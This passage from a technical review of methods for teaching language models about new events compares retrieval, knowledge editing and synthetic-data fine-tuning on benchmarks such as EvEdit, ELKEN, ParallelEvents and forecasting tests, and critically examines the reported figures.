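A system could skip retrieval and put every recent event in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried this on EvEdit with LLaMA2-7B-chat, which could fit at most 59 event descriptions in its prompt. The table rates how consistent the model's text was with the event, from 0 to 1, on questions that the event descriptions answer.

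| Events in the prompt | Completing sentences | Same items, no events | Answering questions | Same items, no events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.324 | 0.739 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.626 | 0.318 | 0.662 | 0.349 |
| 59 | 0.426 | 0.304 | 0.495 | 0.345 |

With 59 events, the model kept about 30 per cent of the benefit it got from a single event when completing sentences, and 38 per cent when answering questions. The fluency of its completions fell from 0.903 to 0.690. On sentences that should be completed with "I don't know", its consistency was 0.308 with 59 events, lower than the 0.383 it reached with none.

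The right event was always in the prompt, so the model evidently had trouble finding or using it among the others. Retrieval avoids this by giving the model only one event or a few. Current models accept far longer prompts than LLaMA2 did, so the limit of 59 no longer applies. The decline may also be much smaller for them, but EvEdit's scores don't show whether it is.

### Retrieval and learning under real change

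ELKEN and EvEdit use invented events, and most of their questions are about the situation just afterwards. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) tests what happens when real facts keep changing. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the general name for answering with retrieved texts in the prompt.

They collected 513 dated facts from Wikipedia for January 2024 to October 2025. The facts cover ten topics, including mergers and acquisitions, natural disasters, company leadership and sports transfers. Each fact has a subject, a relation, an object and a date, as in (world's richest person, held by, Jeff Bezos, 5 March 2024).

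All the models tested had knowledge cutoffs before 2024. The questions cover facts from before 2024, a fact on one later date, several dates, or several subjects at once. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.95% | 11.31% | 1.38% | 1.69% |
| ROME | 10.81% | 2.92% | 0.92% | 0.00% |
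| MEMIT | 25.23% | 7.99% | 1.38% | 0.00% |
| WISE (edits in added parameters) | 46.85% | 11.11% | 1.83% | 1.69% |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 35.14% | 71.15% | 4.13% | 10.17% |
| Plain retrieval | 10.81% | 80.31% | 39.91% | 16.95% |
| Repeated retrieval | 6.31% | 64.52% | 47.25% | 32.20% |
| Chronos | 50.45% | 92.40% | 63.76% | 61.02% |

On new facts, retrieval did much better than methods that change the model's weights, especially when a question required several facts. Those methods tend to replace an old answer with the latest one, which is a problem when each is right for a different date. In one example, a model edited with WISE named Elon Musk as the richest person on all five dates, but this was right for only two. A store of dated facts can keep all five answers.

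Models did much worse on questions about the past with both ordinary forms of retrieval. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 61.26 per cent on questions about the years before 2024 to 9.91 per cent with plain retrieval. But the prompts for both forms tell the model to use only the retrieved facts, and the store contains nothing from before 2024, so a model that follows the instruction can't answer. The drop therefore reflects that instruction more than retrieval in general. Selective contextual reasoning might avoid most of the loss, since it lets the model answer from memory when no stored text is relevant, but Liu, Cao and Li didn't test it.

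Their own method, Chronos, brings the model's memory back in. It works in five steps:

1. The model picks out the names in the question and the period it asks about.
2. For each name, a retriever ranks the stored facts by both meaning and date.
3. The model adds relevant facts that it remembers from before 2024.
4. It checks whether anything is missing, and either supplies it or runs another search.
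5. It answers from a timeline of all these facts and a separate timeline for each name.

The ranking in the second step uses the score

0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × exp(−Δ/180),

where Δ is the number of days between the fact and the period in the question. A fact inside the period gets the full 0.25 for its date, and one that is 180 days outside gets about 0.09.

One question is which company's rising share price caused Musk to lose the top position on 10 September 2025. The store contains the facts that Larry Ellison became the richest person that day and that Oracle's shares surged. The model can answer by combining these facts with its background knowledge that Ellison co-founded Oracle. GPT-4 often failed to combine news and background knowledge in this way on ELKEN.

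The third step accounts for nearly all of Chronos's success on older facts. Without it, GPT-4o's score on them fell from 63.96 to 6.31 per cent, while its scores on newer facts rose slightly.

These scores probably overstate how well retrieval would handle news reports. The store contains short, clean facts, and each is the source of exactly one single-date question. The category with several subjects has only 59 questions, so one answer changes the score by 1.7 points. The topics include mergers and disasters, but the main results combine all ten topics, and each dated fact has only one subject and one object. A merger with two companies, a price and a departing chief executive would again have to be split into separate facts. The benchmark also has no category for answers that an event makes unknown. On ELKEN, five of the six models got these right less often than named answers, even when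 given the whole text.

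## Training the event into the model's weights

A model that had learned an event in training would need no search and no event text in the prompt, and it could use the event even when a question shares no names with the event's description. Fine-tuning the model on the description alone, the obvious method, achieves very little in practice, so most later methods also train the model on the event's consequences.

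### What a model learns from the bare description

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on ELKEN's test events. They trained all of each model's weights to predict the next word of the event descriptions, then asked the factual questions without including the event in the prompt.

| Model | Fine-tuning: questions correct | Fine-tuning: edits with every question correct | Event in the prompt: questions correct |
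|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.3% | 0.0% | 49.9% |
| TULU 2 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 64.5% |

A model that answered "unknown" to every question would have scored 37 per cent. The fine-tuned models must therefore have given some other answer almost every time, presumably the old one in many cases. The training also changed about a third of GPT-J's and Mistral 7B's answers to factual questions that the events don't affect, though some of these changes may be only in wording.

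Even when a model memorises a text in training, it may fail to answer questions that require inference from it. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on new facts from RippleEdits. Accuracy rose from 11.6 to 76.0 per cent on questions whose answer appears word for word in the new fact, but fell from 9.2 to 7.8 per cent on the rest.

This is not surprising, because the training only requires the model to predict the words of the text. The model can memorize the merger announcement without connecting B's new owner, A, with the location of A's head office. Facts from the original training data usually appear in many texts, and some of those texts also state what follows from the facts.

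Models can draw many of these conclusions when the event is in the prompt, so a model can write its own training data by reading the event and generating questions and answers about its consequences. The aim, which researchers call context distillation, is for the trained model to answer as well without the event in its prompt as the original model does with it.

### Self-Edit

Liu and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, Self-Edit, along with their EvEdit benchmark. It has three steps:

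1. The unedited model reads the event and writes a related question.
2. It answers the question with the event in its prompt, or replies "I don't know" if the event doesn't settle the matter.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to the question by reciting the event and then giving the answer.

For the merger, a training example might pair the question "In which country does B's parent company have its head office?" with the whole announcement followed by "Canada". Because the trained model recites the announcement first, it can work out the answer much as it would if the announcement were in the prompt. Liu and colleagues removed the recited text before scoring.

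They trained LLaMA2-7B-chat on 100 events. The table rates how consistent its text is with the event, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Completion | Questions | Undecided, completion | Undecided, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.320 | 0.356 | 0.358 | 0.381 |
| Event descriptions only | 0.340 | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.297 |
| Self-Edit | 0.501 | 0.517 | 0.396 | 0.385 |

Both methods used the same 100 events, so the written-out questions and answers probably account for most of the difference. On the completion task, Self-Edit scored well below the 0.726 that the same model reached with a single event in its prompt, but its 0.502 on 59 events was higher than the model's 0.426 with all 59 in the prompt. Self-Edit's scores hardly vary with the number of events tested, but this is little evidence of how it scales, because Liu and colleagues always trained on 100 events.

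The model remained poor at recognising when an event leaves the answer to a question undecided. When it answered "I don't know", it was right 29.6 per cent of the time, and it gave that answer to only 32.0 per cent of the undecided questions. About one in five questions is undecided, so answering "I don't know" at random would be right about 20 per cent of the time.

### System-2 fine-tuning on New News

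In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) compared different kinds of training material that a model writes for itself. They wrote 75 short news items, almost entirely by hand, with five multiple-choice questions each. The items cover mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and public events. One defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*)·*y*, and one of its questions is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is. In another, a sprinter has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, and one question is who the fastest man is.

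In their method, System-2 fine-tuning, a model reads the news and then produces one of three kinds of material:

- paraphrases of the news;
- implications of the news;
- questions about it, which the model then answers in a separate conversation with the news in its prompt.

Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters answered questions well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. Training on questions and answers worked best. On mathematics and programming, the larger models came close to the scores they got with the news in the prompt.

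A sizeable gap remained in the other three domains, including public events, which makes this result less encouraging for event editing. A new operation or a changed software function has one definite use, which the generated questions can cover repeatedly. The consequences of a political event are more varied, so training on some of them may help less with the rest. Each domain also has only 75 questions.

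Park and colleagues found that the layout of the training examples also matters. Models learned almost nothing when the news came before each question and answer. They call this contextual shadowing and suggest that the model can easily predict the answer from the news just above it, so training changes the model little. Self-Edit's examples also place the event before the answer, but the model must learn to recite the right event from the question alone, which may be most of what Self-Edit teaches.

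They also found that training on the news often made models temporarily worse at using the same news when it was in the prompt. Longer training often restored this ability.

### Background stories and multi-step questions

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that a model learns to use a new fact only if its training tasks can't be solved without it. Their method works as follows:

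1. Gemini 3 writes a background story around the new fact, for example that Robert Sterling is now chief executive of McDonald's.
2. The model recalls related old facts, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that need both, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A filter removes questions that don't depend on the new fact.
3. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
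4. Another copy, the student, learns to respond in the same way, with the story missing from its prompt 90 per cent of the time.

The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word as well as the words it chose. If *c* is the story, *q* the question and *r* the response, training minimises

*D*(*p*ₜ(*r* | *c*, *q*) ‖ *p*ₛ(*r* | *q*)),

where *p*ₜ and *p*ₛ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree completely and grows as they move apart.

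The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on FictBio, a test set of realistic changes, such as new officials, executives and headquarters, in which the people taking the new posts are invented. The first and third score columns cover questions about the consequences of edits, and the other two cover questions that combine two or three new facts.

| Method | Consequences, direct answer | Combined facts, direct answer | Consequences, reasoning first | Combined facts, reasoning first |
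|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.0% | 13.5% | 0.9% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5% | 36.5% | 83.5% | 37.5% |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 88.7% | 62.5% | 92.0% | 84.4% |
| Teacher and student, multi-step questions | 93.8% | 71.9% | 94.4% | 99.0% |

Fine-tuning on reworded direct questions alone, such as who runs McDonald's, was enough to teach the model most consequences of these realistic changes. Multi-step questions helped most when a test question combined several new facts. The 99.0 per cent score is less precise than it looks because the test was probably small. All the scores for combined facts are multiples of 1/96, which suggests that Gao and colleagues averaged three runs on just 32 questions.

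They also tested the same training method with a bare statement of the fact in place of the story, a comparison missing from the work on splitting events into triples. The models did worse at both recalling and applying the fact. Given only the bare fact, the teacher sometimes reasoned that it had to accept the user's claim even though it conflicted with reality, and the student then learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption. This supports editing with descriptions, although a story also contains more information than a bare fact. Each story introduces one main change, so the result may not carry over to a merger that changes many facts at once.

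Other tests by Gao and colleagues show that trained-in knowledge can be shallow. On MQuAKE's invented edits, a model trained only on final answers got 89.0 per cent of the consequence questions right when it answered directly, but 43.6 per cent when it reasoned first. In one case the model recalled the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, called it fictional, and reverted to what it had learned before. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers raised the score with reasoning to 83.0 per cent. On FictBio's realistic changes, the same addition lowered the score on combined facts from 99.0 to 58.3 per cent. Plausible events may therefore need less training to override what a model learned earlier.

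### Methods that don't write out the consequences

Some editing methods accept free text but don't train the model on its consequences. *Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced UnKE, which adapts the locate-then-edit approach. ROME and MEMIT need the subject's position in the prompt. When Deng and colleagues edited at the end of the question instead, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9 to 44.1 per cent and MEMIT's from 74.8 to 37.6. UnKE is designed to edit at the end of the question, when the model has read all of it. It finds an internal state there that would produce the desired text, then adjusts a whole layer, including the part that combines information from different words, so that the question leads to that state. The adjustment is also meant to keep the layer's output the same for earlier words and for samples of ordinary text. UnKE could thus make the full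 merger announcement the answer to "What happened to B?", but it doesn't train the model to use the announcement for a different question, such as where B's parent company has its head office.

PropMEND learns from examples how to edit a model. When a model trains on a sentence, the training algorithm calculates how each weight should change to make the sentence more likely. PropMEND passes these changes through a second network, which learns to alter them so that the edited model can also answer questions about the sentence's consequences. After that, a new edit needs only the sentence. On RippleEdits questions whose answer isn't in the sentence, PropMEND raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 9.2 to 22.4 per cent, the same as putting the sentence in the prompt. The best other editor reached 12.7 per cent. On a second test set, Liu, Durrett and Choi measured 64.0 per cent accuracy when the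 entities and relations were familiar from PropMEND's training, but only 17.7 per cent in the hardest unfamiliar setting. PropMEND seems to learn how particular relations work more than how to draw conclusions in general, which is a serious limitation for new types of event.

### ParallelEvents and its causal questions

The fullest test of training on events comes from Zheng and colleagues, who used their ParallelEvents benchmark to test a training method of their own, Synapse. The benchmark's 41 fictional events include a football World Cup, an American football season, natural disasters, an economic crisis, a British general election and the founding of new cities. Each event is a graph with three kinds of link:

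- An attribute link gives a number, date or similar value, as in (Typhoon Kael, wind speed, 130 knots).
- A relational link connects two entities, as in (Typhoon Kael, location, Japan).
- A causal link connects an event to one that it causes, as in (Typhoon Kael, has effect, 2032 Okinawa floods).

The typhoon's own entry in the graph serves as an event node.

Three kinds of question test the inserted facts. Single-step questions require one link, such as the typhoon's wind speed. Multi-step questions require a chain of about three links on average, and some chains include a causal link. Causal questions cover effects that the graph doesn't list, such as changes in economic activity after a disaster. A model gets a causal question right if it identifies at least one relevant causal event and the correct resulting trend.

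Causal questions resemble ELKEN's questions about tendencies, since their answers are plausible expectations about an invented world. People checked and rewrote all the questions.

### How Synapse trains a model

Synapse starts from a list of facts about an event, written as sentences, and proceeds in five steps:

1. GPT-4.1, the teacher model, writes 6 to 15 news articles per event in different styles and from different points of view, such as those of the winning and losing teams.
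2. It checks the articles against the known facts and rewrites paragraphs that conflict with them. This affected 30.89 per cent of paragraphs.
3. The model being updated trains on the articles by predicting the next word.
4. The teacher writes questions, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and the model trains on these pairs.
5. The model then trains on general preference pairs from a public collection, TULU 3, to protect its other abilities.

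The preferred response to an answerable question contains step-by-step reasoning that leads to the right answer. The rejected response is an outdated answer, an invented one, or a claim not to know. For the merger, it might name C as B's owner, name a company that played no part, or say that the sale is too recent to know about. In 40 per cent of the pairs about events, the question is unanswerable because it concerns an event that never happened or a detail that nobody supplied, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. For these, the preferred response is to decline to answer, and the rejected response is an invented answer.

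The training in step 4 uses direct preference optimisation. Let *x* be a question, *y*⁺ the preferred response, *y*⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before this step. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))]) − λ log π(*y*⁺|*x*),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and λ are both 0.1. The first term falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The second rewards the model for giving the preferred response at all.

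The training and test questions overlap in 1.79 per cent of cases. Zheng and colleagues state that no method has access to the underlying graph, but they also say that Synapse's multi-step training questions come from random paths through it. Synapse's training may therefore have included some information from the graph about which facts belong together.

### Results for 542 facts

In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues inserted 542 facts about 29 events and asked 1,314 questions. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. IKE is an in-context method that retrieves facts for each question, and MEMIT was the best of the four weight-editing methods they tried.

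| Method | All questions | Single-step | Multi-step | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 9.22% | 11.01% | 5.14% | 12.85% |
| IKE, 32 facts in the prompt | 64.23% | 95.52% | 43.96% | 41.39% |
| IKE, all 542 facts in the prompt | 62.41% | 92.91% | 53.47% | 29.31% |
| Synapse | 73.67% | 87.50% | 44.22% | 84.32% |
| Synapse, 10 facts in the prompt | 79.83% | 98.51% | 54.76% | 76.86% |

The paper reports an average of 63.32 per cent for in-context editing across IKE and a similar method, ICE. Four methods that retrieve facts from a graph one step at a time averaged only 17.09 per cent, because they gave no answer 72.53 per cent of the time.

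Synapse's lead over IKE comes entirely from causal questions. With 32 facts in the prompt, IKE did better than Synapse on single-step questions and about as well on multi-step ones. With all 542 facts, IKE beat Synapse by nine points on multi-step questions. This doesn't fit Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that Synapse is better at harder reasoning in general.

Synapse's lead on causal questions is also hard to interpret. The in-context methods declined to answer 44.13 per cent of them, whereas Synapse is explicitly trained not to decline. Part of the gap may reflect Synapse's willingness to make a reasonable guess. Prompting the in-context model to give its best estimate would help to show how much, but Zheng and colleagues don't report such a test. Giving IKE access to Synapse's synthetic data lowered its overall accuracy to 53.6 per cent. Having the data in the prompt is evidently not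 enough, though excessive caution could still be the cause.

Fine-tuning baselines that trained one layer or a small set of added weights (LoRA) on the generated questions averaged 12.02 per cent. This seems too low to be a fair measure of fine-tuning, since training on the preferred responses alone gave 65.16 per cent in a separate test with 150 facts, and Gao and colleagues got good results with LoRA. The System-2 method of Park and colleagues did better than these baselines but scored below Synapse on every type of question.

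On the same 150-fact test, training on one article per event scored 44.76 per cent, and training on six scored 70.54. Preference training alone also scored 70.54 per cent, and combining it with the articles scored 82.15. The articles' success is slightly surprising because they state an event and then discuss its consequences, a layout much like the one that produced contextual shadowing. Variety between articles may reduce the problem.

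Several of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The average gain over earlier methods is 14.23 points in the abstract but 14.32 in the introduction. The introduction also says this gain is over one of the graph-retrieval methods, but the gap to those methods is over 50 points. Averaging the reported scores for all three models tested gives a gain of 14.29 points over the two in-context methods. On LLaMA-3.1 alone, the gain over IKE's best result is 9.4 points. Synapse's total for that model is 73.67 per cent in the main text and 74.11 in the appendix, and the scores by question type match the lower figure.

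### More facts and exact numbers

Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller and larger sets of facts. IKE's score for 1,536 facts is an estimate based on its results on each topic.

| Facts inserted | Events | IKE, all questions | Synapse, all questions | Synapse, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 73.94% | 85.55% | 95.00% |
| 542 | 29 | 64.23% | 73.67% | 84.32% |
| 1,536 | 41 | about 55% | 72.50% | 79.7% |

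Accuracy falls as the number of facts grows, but the larger sets also cover more subjects. The set of 150 facts covers only natural disasters, the set of 542 adds sport, and only the largest set includes elections, cities and the economic crisis. Some of the decline may therefore come from harder subjects. The paper gives two figures for IKE's causal accuracy with 150 facts, 53.0 and 30.00 per cent, and only the higher one is consistent with IKE's total.

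Synapse is weakest on exact numbers. Of the questions that IKE got right and Synapse got wrong, 64.47 per cent asked for a number, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to the trained model's prompt largely solved this, raising single-step accuracy from 87.50 to 98.51 per cent with 542 facts. But causal accuracy fell by more than seven points, even though a caption in the paper describes the combination as best on every type of question. With 1,536 facts, the retrieved text raised causal accuracy instead, from 79.7 to 83.5 per cent. It might make sense to train the model on the broad consequences and look up the figures, though this would bring back the search that training was meant to avoid.

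The computing time is manageable for a major event. For a single disaster with 20 facts, text generation took half an hour and training took 24 minutes on two H100 processors. For 542 facts, generation took about 18 hours and training took about 8.

### Damage to other abilities and its repair

Training on events alone made the models worse at other things. The table shows LLaMA-3.1-8B with 542 facts inserted.

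| Test | Before training | Events only | Events, then general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions) | 32.97% | 26.76% | 31.14% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 44.46% | 40.35% | 43.76% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.15% | 77.22% | 79.11% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 22.79% | 13.95% | 24.83% |
| Declining unanswerable questions | 81.01% | 68.99% | 83.33% |

General preference data repaired most of the damage to this model but less of the damage to Olmo-3-7B, which declined 77.13 per cent of unanswerable questions before training and 65.89 per cent afterwards. On MMLU-Pro, scores fell most in mathematics, computer science and chemistry, probably because news about typhoons and football contains little technical material. With 1,536 facts, event training alone cut LLaMA's IFEval score from 74.15 to 38.63 per cent, and the general data brought it back to 72.09.

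The order of training affects how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. When Zheng and colleagues alternated between event pairs and general pairs at every step, accuracy with 150 facts rose to 89.52 per cent, but the model declined only 2.86 per cent of unanswerable questions. Training on events first gave 85.55 per cent accuracy and a much higher rate of declining, reported as 82.86 per cent in one part of the paper and 70.00 per cent in another. The unanswerable questions concern unknown events and missing details. They don't test whether a model drops an old answer that an event has made false, which ELKEN tests with cases where a chief executive leaves without a successor.

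Synapse's training data for an event also needs questions whose answers the event doesn't change. Zheng and colleagues used Synapse to insert 100 invented changes from a corrected version of MQuAKE. After training on the changes alone, LLaMA-3.1-8B correctly answered 76.00 per cent of new questions about their consequences, but only 10.04 per cent of questions they don't affect. Adding training questions whose answers stay the same raised the second score to 52.07 per cent. The first score rose slightly to 77.00 per cent according to the results table, but the text gives 75.02.

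A more sensitive measure shows some forgetting even after the repair. Zheng and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the right answers about 151 real historical events it had known well. Synapse lowered this probability for 68.9 per cent of them, compared with 94.7 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. A lower probability doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer, but the drops could accumulate over repeated updates.

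Zheng and colleagues inserted all their facts at once, so they couldn't observe this. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on five batches of edits, one after another, and its performance on the earlier batches declined only modestly. But five batches is far fewer than a model would need to keep up with the news for a year.

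## Updating expectations about the future

People follow the news largely to learn what to expect. Someone who hears that company A has bought company B but still considers B's office jobs as safe as before has missed much of what the news means. Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, show how far one report can move expectations. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a case in which a single announcement raised the probability implied by the market price to between 95 and 99 per cent.

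Expectations are also harder to check than facts. If B cuts no jobs in the year after the sale, an estimate that cuts were 70 per cent likely may still have been good, since outcomes with a 30 per cent chance often happen.

### How Peng and colleagues wrote the questions

Peng and colleagues reused the 841 events from ELKEN's factual half, but many of these, such as marriages, have few wider effects. So they had GPT-3.5 invent 100 more events on each of 18 topics, including energy, law, fashion and sport. They removed near-duplicates, which left 674 new events.

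For each event, GPT-3.5 wrote six in-scope questions and two out-of-scope ones, each with three options. In one example from its instructions, the event is a peace deal in the Middle East. An in-scope question is how the global oil market might change, and the correct answer is that supply increases. An out-of-scope question is how the average temperature in Russia might change. Two of the six in-scope questions had to be about something other than the event's subject, so this half of ELKEN covers more than the factual half, which is limited to direct participants.

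Peng and colleagues had first tried questions written by people, but these took a lot of work and were too similar. In a sample of 100 of GPT-3.5's questions, about 85 per cent had the right answer. An annotation company then checked the whole test set, judging each question twice. Annotators accepted an answer if they thought the tendency was more than 50 per cent likely, and they agreed with each other 95.6 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues dropped the questions on which the annotators disagreed or rejected the answer, leaving 3,968 in-scope and 940 out-of-scope test questions.

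The correct answer to every out-of-scope question is "no significant change", because GPT-3.5 was told to consider only the event. This makes locality hard to interpret. Asked about Russia's temperature with no event in the prompt, a model might answer "increase" because the climate is warming. With the peace deal in the prompt, it might read the question as being about the deal's effects and answer "no significant change". The second answer is correct, but it lowers the model's locality score because it differs from the first. GPT-4 kept only 49.8 per cent of its multiple-choice answers to out-of-scope questions when the event was in its prompt, and this ambiguity may explain some of the changes.

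### Multiple choice and free answers

Peng and colleagues asked the in-scope questions in two formats. In one, the model picks an option. In the other, it writes an answer in its own words, and GPT-4 marks the answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, comprehensiveness and overall quality. The reported score is the share of answers with full marks. The table shows the early 2024 results with the event in the prompt.

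| Model | Multiple choice: correct | Free answers: full marks overall | Full marks for correctness | Full marks for comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 49.6% | 13.7% | 41.5% | 4.7% |
| TULU 2 | 75.9% | 43.8% | 55.4% | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.0% | 59.6% | 62.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6% | 66.6% | 69.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 73.0% | 71.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 75.2% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 38.8% |

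GPT-4 scored 89.3 per cent on these questions and 73.5 per cent on the factual ones, but this may not mean that models handle expectations better than facts, because many of the questions about expectations seem easy to guess. Mistral 7B got 65.4 per cent of them right after fine-tuning on the event descriptions, with no event in its prompt. The fine-tuning had taught it very little about the events' factual consequences and had changed none of its multiple-choice answers to out-of-scope questions, so it would probably have scored about 65 per cent without having heard of the events. Some questions also reveal the event, such as one about how "the integration of the metaverse platform" could influence the job market.

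GPT-3.5 did best in multiple choice, but it had written the questions and the answers. Although GPT-4 did best in free answers, it also graded them. Gemini Pro scored low on free answers mostly because it refused questions on safety grounds.

One of the paper's authors checked GPT-4's grading by marking 120 answers by hand, half from Mistral 7B and half from GPT-4. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.744 and the Kendall correlation was 0.698, where 1 means identical rankings. GPT-4 gave slightly higher marks, averaging 4.34 against the human's 4.15. The two graders agreed fairly well on which answers were better, but this is less reassuring for a score that counts only full marks, because a slightly generous grader can turn many fours into fives. Peng and colleagues don't give separate averages for the two models, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers.

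### The objection to scoring tendencies

He and colleagues left out the half of ELKEN on tendencies because factors other than the event also influence them, and Ren and colleagues left it out for the same reason. For example, if Messi joins Inter Milan while half the stadium is closed for repairs, ticket revenue may well fall, even though the transfer itself pushed it up. A model that knows about the repairs and predicts a fall would be marked wrong.

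This is a good objection to a test that asks what will happen and accepts one answer, but it is much weaker against a test of how far the event moves a forecast. We can ask a model for the probability of higher ticket revenue before it learns of the transfer, ask again afterwards, and score the difference. The repairs lower both forecasts, so most of their effect cancels out. The model can still get the direction or size of the difference wrong.

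Suppose two candidates, Lind and Moro, are equally likely to win an election. Lind has promised to raise the minimum wage. A well-informed observer thinks a rise within a year is 70 per cent likely if Lind wins and 10 per cent likely if Moro does. Before the election, the observer's forecast is therefore

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

When Lind wins, the forecast goes up to 70 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent is the chance that other factors, such as a recession or a hostile parliament, prevent the rise. The table compares this revision with those of three imaginary models. The last column gives the expected Brier score if 70 per cent is the right probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the rise happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

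| Forecaster | Before | After | Change | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 40% | 70% | +30 points | 0.21 |
| Model that moves too little | 40% | 45% | +5 points | 0.27 |
| Model that moves too much | 40% | 95% | +55 points | 0.27 |
| Model that moves the wrong way | 40% | 30% | −10 points | 0.37 |

The first two models' predictions move in the right direction, but not by the right amount. Both models would still get full marks on a multiple-choice question about whether the result makes a wage rise more likely.

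A single outcome is also a poor guide to which forecaster is better. If Lind's government fails to raise the wage, the observer's Brier score is 0.49, while the model that barely changed its forecast gets a better score of 0.20. The better forecaster reliably scores better only over many questions.

Bayes' rule gives how much to revise a forecast if we can estimate how likely the news was under each outcome. In this example, Lind wins in 87.5 per cent of the cases where the wage rises and in 25 per cent of those where it doesn't. Lind's win is 3.5 times as likely if the wage rises, so the odds of a rise should be multiplied by 3.5, from 2:3 to 7:3. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested a way to get such factors from a language model by having it rate from 0 to 10 how typical the new observations would look under each hypothesis. The limited scale caps how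 far one piece of news can move the forecast.

Researchers can also test belief revision without knowing the outcome. Before the election, the observer considers a 30-point rise and a 30-point fall in their estimate equally likely, so the expected change is zero. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a general measure. If we can predict from a model's starting belief which way it will move, the model is not revising rationally. But a model that never updates on news also passes, so the test can't show whether revisions are large enough. To assess that, researchers have mostly compared models with human forecasters.

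### Comparing revisions with those of human forecasters

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) is the first detailed comparison of this kind. It uses yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates into a community forecast. Each question had at least 100 forecasts and appeared after October 2023.

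To find news that might have changed people's minds, they looked at the comments on each question. For each substantial comment, they searched Google for articles from the preceding week and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-news pairs.

Each model then made two forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10. For the first, the prompt gave the date when the question appeared. For the second, it gave the date of the news item and a short excerpt. Yuan and colleagues tested three small models that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, and three ordinary models of the same sizes. They scored each revision in three ways:

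- Direction is the share of cases in which the model and the community both moved up, both moved down or both stayed still.
- Size is the average squared difference between the model's change and the community's.
- Calibration, as they use the word, is the change in the squared gap between the model's forecast and the community's. A positive number means that the gap grew after the news.

| Model | Same direction as the community | Squared difference in size | Change in the gap |
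|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 25.3% | 0.0258 | +0.0232 |
| Qwen 1.5B, ordinary | 23.7% | 0.0262 | +0.0238 |
| Qwen 7B, reasoning | 35.3% | 0.0232 | +0.0210 |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 26.0% | 0.0256 | +0.0231 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 33.6% | 0.0237 | +0.0214 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 22.0% | 0.0267 | +0.0244 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often update in the right direction but by far too little. The table doesn't support the claim about direction. Picking "up", "down" or "still" at random would match the community a third of the time, and only two of the six models did better than that, by at most two percentage points. Using probabilities taken from the models' output instead of their stated scores gave similar results.

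The larger reasoning models did better when asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Qwen 7B then matched the community 46.8 per cent of the time and Llama 8B 49.2 per cent. The two-forecast method may have done worse partly because a model can move its forecast only in steps of about ten points, while even a tiny shift in the community forecast counted as a move.

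It is hard to tell from these numbers whether models change too little. A squared difference of about 0.025 means that the two changes typically differ by about 16 points, but it does not show which was larger. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, likewise notes that the study never directly compares the size of the models' changes with the size of people's. The study also does not report the score of a model that never revises, which would show whether revising helped.

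The community forecasts also went through a conversion that the models' forecasts didn't. If *P* is the probability that the community gave to the correct outcome, Yuan and colleagues used

*h* = σ(log₂(*P*/0.5)).

If σ is the standard logistic function, it converts a community forecast of 90 per cent to 0.70, while a model's 9 out of 10 stays at about 0.9. A rise in the community forecast from 60 to 90 per cent shrinks from 30 points to about 13, so a model that matched the original rise exactly would seem to overreact. The conversion also affects the growing gap in the last column.

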